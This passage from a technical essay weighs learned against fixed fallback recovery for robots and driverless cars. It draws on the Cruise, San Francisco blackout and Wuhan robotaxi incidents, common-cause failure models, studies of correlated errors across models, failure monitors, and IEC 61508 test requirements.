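Supporters reply that learned recovery should be compared with the best available alternative, and that even an unproven recovery can be much better than an uncontrolled fall. This argument is strong when the machine is already falling. But Ju and colleagues compared VAPS only with continuing the flip and with other learned policies. They did not test simpler responses, such as curling up or damping, which makes the motors resist movement. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a commercial controller that uses damping to turn an unavoidable fall into a controlled one. The VAPS results therefore show that learned recovery is better than no recovery, but do not show whether it is better than a simple recovery.

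The comparison must also account for changes in how people use the machine. VAPS reduced head impacts per flip by a factor of about 17, so a team that responded by attempting 20 times as many flips would cause more head impacts in total. Ju and colleagues recommend VAPS for testing partly trained policies. That is reasonable if the robot can damage only itself, but near people, a better recovery could encourage riskier behaviour.

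The argument for a learned recovery holds when:

- No verified recovery works from the machine's current state. If one does, the decision module should use it.
- Slowing the machine down, redesigning it or giving up the task would cost more than the remaining risk justifies.
- The learned recovery outperforms the best simple alternative in tests that start from realistic handover states, including tests on the real machine.
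- The trigger leaves enough time and space for the recovery, and people are out of reach if it fails.

A robot practising flips in an empty laboratory comes close to meeting these conditions, although its learned recovery still needs to be compared with damping or curling up. The case is harder to make for a humanoid carrying boxes through a warehouse, because it can usually put both feet down and stand still.

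## Whether stopping is safe: evidence from driverless cars

A car does not fall over when it stops, so a fixed recovery action should suit a car better than it suits a humanoid. Three events on public roads test this. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car made a pedestrian's injuries much worse by moving after it had stopped. In San Francisco in 2025 and Wuhan in 2026, driverless cars blocked streets by stopping and not moving again.

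### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, crossed an intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian who had paused in its lane and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Koopman (2024), reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned. One, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, is a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

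The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
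| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The car registers a fault in its wheel movements and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. After a collision, the car's stopping response depended on the estimated severity of the impact, which was based partly on where the object had struck the car. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but this side impact triggered an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did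 not treat its position as a valid place to stop.

The published record does not show that a learned model chose the pullover. Exponent says the car used deep learning to predict other road users' movements. Koopman blames a prediction of this kind for an earlier mistake, when the car sped up towards the pedestrian as she crossed its lane because it predicted she would be gone in time. From the published description, the collision response appears to follow rules that link severity to a type of stop, but Cruise redacted the details and most of the section on planning. The crash is therefore poor evidence for or against letting a learned model choose the recovery action.

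The dragging incident is better evidence about fixed actions. If the car had followed a rule to stay where it was after any collision, it would not have dragged the woman. A fixed response also ended the dragging. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the car into one of five "degraded states", each with its own prescribed response, in this case to slow down and stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The comparison of wheel speeds limited the harm even though the perception software never recognised that a person was under the car.

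A verified menu could also have prevented the dragging, but only with a strict filter. The certified region for a pullover would have to exclude any state where someone might be under the car. With the lidar's view blocked just after an impact, the software could not have ruled that out, so a conservative filter would have removed the pullover from the menu. A generated recovery would probably have failed as the real one did, because its runtime check would have tested the path only against objects the car was tracking, which no longer included the woman.

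The side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, so supporters of learned choosers can argue that a model that examined this image might have kept the car still. But Cruise's own software briefly detected the legs without classifying or tracking them, which shows that a car may not use the information its cameras capture.

### The San Francisco blackout

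On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reported that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later. Traffic signals went dark across the city, where Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally, a car asks for remote confirmation before it crosses. With so many signals out at once, these requests formed a backlog, and cars stood in the road waiting for replies.

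At a hearing on the consequences in March 2026, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled cars. The two figures may describe the same stops, since one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

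The first explanations differed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out mobile networks. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost contact with the remote staff, that they might have rejected the staff's suggestions, or that the company might have had a poor system for managing more requests than its staff could handle. Waymo's later statement about a backlog fits the third explanation best. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

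Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose that 40 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. If an outage produces 100 requests a minute, a quarter more than they can handle, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer and may block the street in the meantime.

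A supporter of fixed actions can argue that the blackout does only limited damage to their case. Treating a dark signal as a four-way stop is a fixed rule, and it worked thousands of times. The trouble arose because cars also paused in a live lane to ask for confirmation. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross "more decisively", which should reduce the number of requests. The company did not describe this as a new way of choosing recovery actions.

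A menu could still have helped the cars that had to wait. A written rule could choose from it, for example by having a car turn into a side street and park after 30 seconds without an answer. Waymo did something similar during the outage when it instructed its whole fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves.

The gridlock is the strongest case for generating recovery actions rather than choosing them from a menu. Smith observed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so particular cars might have to move first. A planner that controlled the whole fleet could work out that sequence, which a menu designed for one car at a time would not contain. Nobody has published a test of such a planner under blackout conditions.

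### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters reported that police blamed a "system failure" and said that the passengers had got out safely, nobody was hurt and the investigation was continuing. A traffic officer said in a video published by a Chinese news outlet that at least 100 cars were involved. TechNode (2026), citing witnesses and passengers, described cars standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

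Other press reports go further than the police did. In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. It also reported that there were several rear-end collisions, that a passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and that the emergency button and phone in the car were no help. Two days after the event, Internet Info Agency (2026) had also reported rear-end collisions, but it attributed the claim of a broken communication link to experts. Collisions without injuries would be consistent with the police statement.

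Passengers' experiences also varied. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), one passenger reports waiting ten minutes for staff who were supposed to arrive in five, then pressing the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and said the passenger could leave. The door opened normally.

The city's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Apollo Go had not disclosed a cause, and no official finding appears to have been public by then. The service had already restarted in some outlying districts of Wuhan. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China had begun to authorise robotaxis again by late July.

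The missing finding matters because whether stopping was a good choice depends on which of the two likely kinds of failure occurred. If the cars stopped because they lost contact with the cloud, their cameras, steering and brakes may all have been working. In that case, they could have driven to the side of the road, and stopping in a fast lane was a poor action to have fixed in advance. A draft Chinese safety standard completed in June would require a car to use its own systems to handle a lost connection. But if the fault disabled the onboard driving software, an immediate stop may have been the best action left.

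Either way, the case for having a learned model choose the recovery action is weak. A written rule could tell the car to pull over if its sensors and steering still work, and to stop in its lane if they don't. The car might need learned perception to find a gap in traffic to reach the kerb, but it wouldn't need a learned model to choose between the two actions. If the press account is correct, what happened in Wuhan is evidence against using the same action for every fault, and even a choice of two actions would be an improvement.

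### Where a stopped car is dangerous

When a car stops in a live lane, other drivers have to avoid it. Exponent cites research suggesting that drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver travelling at 25 m/s who takes that long to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s², as the lorry does, needs 112.5 to 137.5 metres to stop. At 11 m/s (40 km/h), the driver needs only 34 to 45 metres. Stopping in lane can therefore be reasonable on a city street but dangerous on a motorway.

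Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that stopping without examining the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may end in a minimal risk condition, they write, "but so can any other maneuver". They cite earlier simulations, by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind. The researchers varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions. The simulated scenario is close to what the press described in Wuhan, although a person was driving the simulated vehicle remotely.

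Brettin and colleagues also distinguish a minimal risk condition from a *safe state*, in which the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Smith wants to close the gap between the two by adding a minimum requirement to the definition of a minimal risk condition in SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation, so that some stops would be too poor to qualify. A level 4 car is supposed to manage its own fallback, whereas a level 3 car relies on a person. By the same reasoning, Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help in a way that a human driver would not.

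Pulling over does not always solve the problem. Tandon and colleagues list a case from Austin in 2024 in which several driverless cars pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In another, from 2026, a car stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. Tandon and colleagues conclude that cars need to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and other people at the scene, and to accept remote guidance. Their cases come from news stories and public hearings, which are more likely to cover stops that went wrong, so they don't show how often stopping causes such problems.

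Once a car has stopped, someone has to decide what it does next. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine this decision for privately owned cars and compare three options: stay, return to traffic, or "limp" to a better place with reduced capability. In a motorway lane, they see a strong reason to move, but moving has its own dangers:

- The remote operator may lose the connection halfway and leave the car somewhere worse.
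- The original fault may make the car swerve into another lane.
- Drivers who have come to expect a stationary car may be confused when it starts to move.

On a motorway's hard shoulder, staying put usually carries the least risk, and on slower roads there is more time to decide. Kröger and Brettin developed these ideas by drawing decision trees for five causes of stopping, in two sessions with at most eight experts. They say the risk levels in their diagrams are only illustrative, so the paper identifies situations that need study but does not measure them.

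They also suggest that a car should perhaps not drive on roads where it could not reach an acceptable stop. Brettin and colleagues propose a similar limit for remotely driven vehicles, which would use a separate on-board system to stop if the connection failed. For example, the lorry might avoid motorways without a hard shoulder. This would keep the fallback a simple, fixed action, but it would close some routes. It would not have prevented the trouble in San Francisco, where normally suitable streets became unsuitable within minutes. Kröger and Brettin add that a shoulder with room for one car may not have room for a fleet.

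### Waiting for remote help

Koopman mainly recommends that after a collision, the car wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves, even if it blocks traffic, because the scene may be too confused for its software to interpret and a mistake can have severe consequences. He argues that the car should, at the very least, know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath it.

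In the Cruise crash, waiting for remote staff would have had little downside. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, a little over three seconds after it first stopped. They could see that it had hit someone, but by then it was already pulling over. Eight minutes after the crash, emergency crews were at the scene asking the remote staff to keep the car still. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier strandings may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the road quickly. In one such stranding in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.

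The blackout and the Wuhan stoppage show the risk of relying on this help. In San Francisco, it came late because so many cars requested it at once. In Wuhan, staff did not reach some passengers when promised, and if the cars had lost their connection, nobody could have directed them remotely. Koopman accepts that companies must prepare for such events, and argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout by requiring proof that the fleet could cope with an earthquake.

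Help may also be of limited use when it arrives. Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote operator may be responsible for several vehicles, may have to act suddenly after a long quiet period, and sees the scene mainly through the stopped car's sensors. If those sensors cannot show the space beneath the car, the operator cannot check it.

How long a car should wait depends on what waiting costs. Let *p* be the probability that moving will injure someone the car has not detected, and *H* the harm if it does. Let *r* be the expected harm from each minute of standing still, including collisions and delayed ambulances. If the remote operator can remove the danger of moving, waiting *T* minutes is worthwhile when

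rT < pH

The longest worthwhile wait is therefore pH/r. If p is 1% after a collision and H is 100 units, pH is 1. On a quiet city street where r is 0.01, the car should wait for up to 100 minutes. In a motorway lane where r is 0.2, the limit is five minutes. If the car is blocking an ambulance, r rises sharply and the limit falls.

If the car has stopped without a collision, only because it lost its connection, p might be 0.01% instead of 1%. The limit would then fall from 100 minutes to one minute on the city street, and to three seconds in the motorway lane. These numbers are invented, but they show how Koopman can be right about collisions even though waiting worked badly in San Francisco and may have done so in Wuhan. A written rule could keep the car still after an impact and have it clear the lane after a lost connection or an unanswered request, provided that its sensors and steering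 still work.

An earthquake would be a harder test because it could cause collisions and cut communications at the same time. A car with someone underneath might have to stay still for hours, while another a few metres away might have to move to let an ambulance through. People at the scene would need a way to move or release the cars themselves. A stopped car also can't always wait indefinitely. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

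### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the outcome of every fallback activation, grouped by manoeuvre and type of road. The published figures do not provide this. For Wuhan, even the number of cars is an estimate. The San Francisco figures cover nearly 1,600 long stops and more than 7,000 crossings, but they do not show how many stops followed a request for confirmation, where the cars were, or how many stops led to a collision or delayed an emergency vehicle.

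For each activation, operators would need to record:

- what triggered it, and which sensors and controls still worked;
- which recovery actions were available and which one the car took;
- the type of road, the traffic speed and where the car stopped;
- how long it stayed there, when it asked for help and when help arrived;
- any later movement, collision, injury or obstruction of emergency crews.

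The records would have to include uneventful stops, because nobody can calculate a rate without them. They would also have to cover many activations. If one manoeuvre led to a collision once in 1,000 uses and another twice in 1,000, a study would need about 23,500 activations of each, on each type of road, to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Companies could reach such numbers sooner by pooling their records and counting near misses as well as collisions.

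A simple comparison of rates could still mislead. Cars tend to pull over when the kerb is clear and stop in the lane when it is not, so pullovers would look safer even if the manoeuvre itself made no difference. Researchers would have to compare stops that involved similar faults, traffic and free space. A company could also choose between two actions at random when both pass every safety check and engineers have no reason to prefer either.

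On types of road where stopping in the lane does no more harm than pulling over, the fixed stop should remain the standard. If pulling over is safer in conditions that engineers can write down, such as working sensors and no recent impact, a written rule for choosing from a menu of actions would be enough. A learned chooser would be justified only if it reduced harm further than that rule on activations it had not seen in training.

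## Whether the original fault also disables the recovery

A fallback usually starts because something unusual has happened, and learned models are least reliable in unusual conditions. Critics of learned recovery therefore expect the fault that disables the normal controller to disable the recovery too. In the Cruise crash, for instance, the car's software misidentified the impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. The strength of this objection depends on how often the normal controller and the recovery fail together.

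### The beta-factor model

Suppose the lorry's normal controller and its recovery each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail about once in a million. The *beta-factor model*, a standard tool in reliability engineering, drops that assumption. A fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both channels, and the rest affect one channel at a time. If each channel fails with probability p, then

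P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

If a tenth of failures are shared (β = 0.1), the chance that both channels fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. Shared failures account for nearly all of this, so removing every independent failure from both channels would lower the total by less than 1%. Reducing β to 0.01 would lower it to about 1 in 91,000.

For a fallback, β is also roughly how often the recovery fails when the normal controller has already failed, which is when the lorry needs it. In this example that is about 10% of the time, even though the recovery fails on only 0.1% of demands overall.

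A single β hides large differences between causes. If the recovery brakes using radar, β is close to 0 for low sun that blinds the camera and close to 1 for a fault in a power supply that both channels share. Engineers often have to set β by judgement because joint failures are too rare to count.

### What the two channels can share

The simplest way for one fault to disable both normal driving and the recovery is through a sensor they share. If a lorry's camera fails, a recovery that needs that camera to find the shoulder fails too, while one that brakes using radar still works. Adding sensors helps only if they fail separately. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software that combines camera, lidar and radar copes reasonably well when sunlight blinds the camera, because the radar still measures distance. The software can fail when a software fault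 freezes or delays the data before it combines them, or when an outside disturbance coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor and the result looks like ordinary clutter.

Two controllers with separate code may still read the same list of detected objects. If the perception software leaves a stationary queue of traffic off that list, the normal controller drives towards the queue and a runtime check finds nothing in the way, even though both are working correctly. The check can catch this error only if it makes its own estimate of what is ahead from the raw sensor data.

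The recovery can use a second perception network, but that network may have the same gaps in its training data as the first. If neither was trained on images of overturned trailers, both may fail to detect one. The risk is greater if one network was trained to imitate the other, because it may have copied the other's mistakes.

The last shared cause, an input that is unfamiliar or difficult for every model, remains even when the models are trained on different data. Heavy spray can hide a trailer from any network that relies on cameras, whoever trained it. Littlewood and Rushby's warning that two channels tend to fail on the same difficult demands applies here too.

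Even a fixed recovery, such as the lorry's simple lane stop, may depend on the failed camera or the incomplete object list. A learned recovery is usually more vulnerable to the original fault because it needs more information. For example, a model that chooses between stopping in the lane and stopping on the shoulder needs data on whether the shoulder is clear, which a fixed lane stop doesn't require.

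### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured shared errors among networks that detect objects for a simulated car, counting both missed objects and false detections. The table gives the average share of objects on which every version was wrong.

| Arrangement | Shared errors |
|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% |
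| The same detector on five cameras | 9.7% |
| Two different detectors, one camera | 9.6% |
| Five different detectors, one camera | 4.4% |

Based on the reported figures, the two detectors would both have been wrong on only about 3.4% of objects if their errors had been independent. The actual overlap was nearly three times as large. Pairs of similar detectors from the YOLO family shared errors on about 15% of objects, compared with 7% for the best pair of different designs. But diversity also leads to frequent disagreement. At least one of the five detectors was wrong on 37% of objects, so a trigger that fired at every disagreement would fire constantly.

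For language models, which some designers use to choose or check a recovery, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the overlap through the correlation ρ between two models' errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both error rates equal a small p, the second term is about ρp, so ρ plays the role of β. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to label claims true or false from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims labeled true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

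Changing families made little difference partly because errors were so common that many would have coincided by chance. Correlation matters more when errors are rare. If each model were wrong once in 1,000 cases, the same drop in ρ would reduce joint errors by about 28%. Even then, the two models would be wrong together about 260 times as often as independent ones.

Better models may still make the same errors as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest comparison covers 349 models, found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On one benchmark, two models with no publicly stated relationship gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

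Measuring models in pairs can also understate how often a larger group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than the 2.1% predicted from their pairwise correlations. A few grading errors would noticeably change a count of 17, but Chen's 95% interval (3.0% to 8.1%) lies above the prediction.

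These experiments show that independence is a poor default assumption, but they do not give a value of β for the lorry, because they used written questions and ordinary simulated driving rather than fallbacks. β could be higher in an emergency, because difficult cases are more likely to trigger a fallback.

### Whether the trigger notices

A recovery can't help if the trigger misses the fault, and many triggers for learned robot controllers are also learned. Researchers often evaluate such a trigger by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect trigger.

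Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image used by a simulated robot, and its success rate fell from 57% to 17%. A monitor fitted to this disturbance scored 0.972 at picking out the moments before a failure, but only 0.689 when the image shifted about instead. With undisturbed images, the monitor averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of 100 undisturbed attempts. The study was small and used the same tasks and starting positions for fitting and testing, so 0.972 is probably too high.

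*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure monitors on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and altered lighting. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For one robot controller, an existing monitor scored 0.41, and adding disturbed examples to its training and calibration raised this to 0.54. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed. For a second controller, the improved monitor scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

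A threshold tuned on some tasks can also produce more false alarms on others. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tuned a monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of successful simulated runs, but on held-out tasks it did so in 26.5%. They calculated that even with perfect detection of failures, a false alarm rate above 2.0% to 3.3% would waste more time on unnecessary resets than early stopping saved. Their calculation treats a failure only as lost time, so a machine that could injure someone would justify far more false alarms.

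Some published scores may also overstate how well monitors detect failures. Successful robot runs often end early, while failed runs continue until a time limit, so an alarm that goes off late will catch mostly failures. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared a monitor called FIPER with a clock that had no sensors. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks, scoring 0.971 against 0.712 on one of them. The clock never did significantly better on a measure that rewards early alarms, so FIPER was detecting something beyond elapsed time on at least some tasks.

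A monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of failures in held-out simulated runs and raised false alarms in 3% of successful ones. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, which may be soon enough to stop the robot but is too late to prevent the failure.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found that a monitor may not need access to the internal state of the network it checks. The study tested how well monitors could predict when a learned driving planner's path would be off by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor that read the planner's internal state had an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path had an AUROC of 0.924, and adding the internal state did not clearly improve it. Designers can therefore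 run such a monitor as a separate component, but it still depends on a path that the planner computed from possibly faulty perception.

### Recovering without the suspect sensors

Designers can avoid having to estimate β by building a recovery that does not use the suspect information. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) assume that neural perception can fail in any way but that a few other measurements remain accurate. For example, a drone that loses its vision may be unable to determine its position, but its internal sensors still measure its tilt and speed.

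Their method builds on *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a controller plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again. At every step, Fallback-Safe MPC does the following:

1. It plans a normal path using the full state estimate, and a fallback path that responds only to the trusted measurements.
2. It requires the fallback path to reach a recovery set within a fixed time, despite any disturbance in the model and any perception error up to a chosen limit.
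3. It makes both paths start with the same command, so carrying out that command keeps the fallback available.
4. If the trigger fires, the machine follows the fallback path from the previous step, which the controller computed before it suspected the perception.

Once the machine is in the recovery set, a simple policy must keep it there using only the trusted measurements. A drone that has landed in a field meets this condition because it needs no sensors to stay put, but one hovering in a small space may not, since wind can push it sideways without the trusted sensors detecting it.

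Step 2 also restricts normal operation. Suppose the lorry is 2.55 metres wide and drives in the centre of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, leaving 0.475 metres on each side. If the camera fails and the lorry's heading is wrong by half a degree, it drifts sideways about 0.9% of the distance it travels. At 25 m/s, with the stronger brakes, it needs 67.5 metres to stop and drifts 0.59 metres, which takes it out of the lane. At 22 m/s it stops within 53 metres and drifts 0.46 metres. The lorry would therefore have to drive no faster than about 22 m/s even while the camera was working.

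Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a road without being forced to land on it. Their controller kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and moved on only after finding a fallback path to the far side. Another controller, which looked for a landing place only after its vision failed, crash-landed on the road.

Their safety proof requires the trigger to fire no later than the first step at which the perception error exceeds the chosen limit. They calibrate the trigger with conformal prediction, the statistical method used for the learned safety filters described earlier. If the calibration data contain n perception faults, the probability of missing a new one is at most

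δ + 1/(n + 1)

where δ is a tolerance the designer chooses. In a flight simulator, they tested this on an aircraft taxiing down a runway, with a network trained only on images of clear mornings. The fallback was to brake when rain, snow or darkness made the network unreliable. After 100 calibration runs, they carried out 900 test runs. With the total risk limit set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback started, the aircraft would have left the runway without it.

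Such data cannot guarantee a very low failure rate. Even with δ close to zero, bounding misses at one in 1,000 takes about 1,000 recorded faults, and the bound weakens if real conditions differ from the calibration runs. The method also assumes that the trusted sensors never fail, so a power fault that disabled them along with the camera would defeat it.

This approach allows a learned recovery if it uses only trusted measurements and engineers can verify that it reaches the recovery set. But a model that cannot use the camera may be unable to tell whether the shoulder is clear, and so loses much of its advantage over a fixed stop. In AESOP, the delivery-drone system, the drone keeps every landing area within reach, but the language model still chooses among them using a description of the camera images.

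### How driving companies divide the work

Waymo combines a learned driver with a separate check. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI alone is not enough because even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard validation layer that verifies the paths its generative driving model produces. A later Waymo blog post (2026) calls the layer "independent" and describes it as a separate, "AI-based" system that monitors every proposed path.

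"Independent" could refer to separate software, training data or sensors, and each would remove a different shared cause of failure. Training data matters because Waymo's onboard driving models learn from larger "teacher" models. If the validation layer learned from the same teachers, it could have some of the same gaps even though it runs separately. Waymo's long driving record can't show whether it does, because it measures the driver and the layer together.

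Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses three components. The *primary* produces an answer, such as where the lane is. The *guardian* checks whether that answer is valid. If it isn't, the car uses the answer from the *fallback*. Mobileye's *Driving AI* explains that a majority vote would not always work, because three systems might output three different answers, such as turning left, turning right and going straight.

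In a set of slides, Mobileye presents a theorem about this scheme. If each component fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the error of the whole is of order ε². The reason is that a wrong result requires at least two of the three to fail:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
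- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

If each of the three components fails independently with probability ε = 1/1,000, at least two fail together about three times in a million. But if a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the rate rises to about one in 10,000, roughly 34 times as high. The theorem assumes that failures are independent, so it can't be used to show that they are.

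Nvidia pairs a learned driver with a classical safety stack, which is conventional driving software built on explicit rules and models. Of the three, this is the closest to Simplex and to SafetyNet's combination of a learned planner and written rules. Because the two systems use different methods, they are less likely to share gaps in training. But if the classical software gets its list of objects from the same perception networks as the learned driver, both will miss any object those networks miss.

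All three arrangements are reasonable ways to reduce β, but no measured joint failure rate appears to be public for any of them. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) describes mean time between failures as a key benchmark for self-driving systems, but a figure for the whole vehicle would not show whether its two channels fail on the same cases.

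### Counting joint failures

Running both channels on the same hard cases and counting how often they fail together would settle the question. The cases should include real and simulated faults, and neither channel should have seen them in training. For each case, the team would record whether the normal controller failed, whether the trigger fired in time and whether the recovery then reached a safe state. A missed or late trigger should count as a failure of the recovery channel.

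The team should introduce the fault in the raw camera, radar or lidar data, so that it can spread to everything that uses them. If the team corrupts the planned path, the perception output stays intact and the test will not reveal whether the recovery depends on it. The recovery also has to run in a simulator or on a test track, since replaying recordings cannot test a choice of action.

The lower the β the team wants to demonstrate, the more cases it needs. If the recovery succeeds every time, the team needs 29 failures of the normal controller to show with 95% confidence that the recovery fails in fewer than 10% of such cases, and 299 to show that it fails in fewer than 1%. If the normal controller fails once in 1,000 demands, collecting 299 natural failures takes about 300,000 demands. Injecting faults deliberately would produce failures sooner, but the result would then depend on the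 mix of faults, so the team should report each type separately.

A fixed recovery should be tested on the same cases as the learned one. If both use the same camera, each may fail alongside the normal controller equally often, and common-cause failure would then give no reason to prefer either. If the fixed recovery works where both the normal controller and the learned recovery fail, the decision module should use it for that type of fault.

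## How a rarely used recovery can be shown to work, and what standards accept

A recovery that shares no faults with the normal controller can still be badly designed, and engineers get few chances to find out because a good system seldom uses it. Counting real activations is the most direct but slowest way to test it.

### Counting faultless activations

Suppose the recovery fails with probability p each time the trigger fires, and that activations are independent. The probability of n activations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n faultless activations, a team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

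3/n

The lorry's makers need about 30,000 faultless activations to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the trigger fires once every 10,000 miles, that takes 300 million miles. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 activations, or 470 million miles.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses the same arithmetic. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reproduces the 2000 edition of the standard's seventh part. It requires 300 runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and 690,000 to show one below 1 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence. The component must also have an unchanged specification, at least a year of service history, and no safety-related failures.

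The standard also gives the example of a routine that detects hardware faults. A period in which no hardware failed does not count as evidence that the routine works. Likewise, miles in which the trigger never fired do not count as evidence that the lorry's recovery works.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that is rarely needed, each level limits the probability that it fails when needed.

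| Level | Failure probability must be below | Faultless activations for 95% confidence | Miles, at one activation per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 290,000 |
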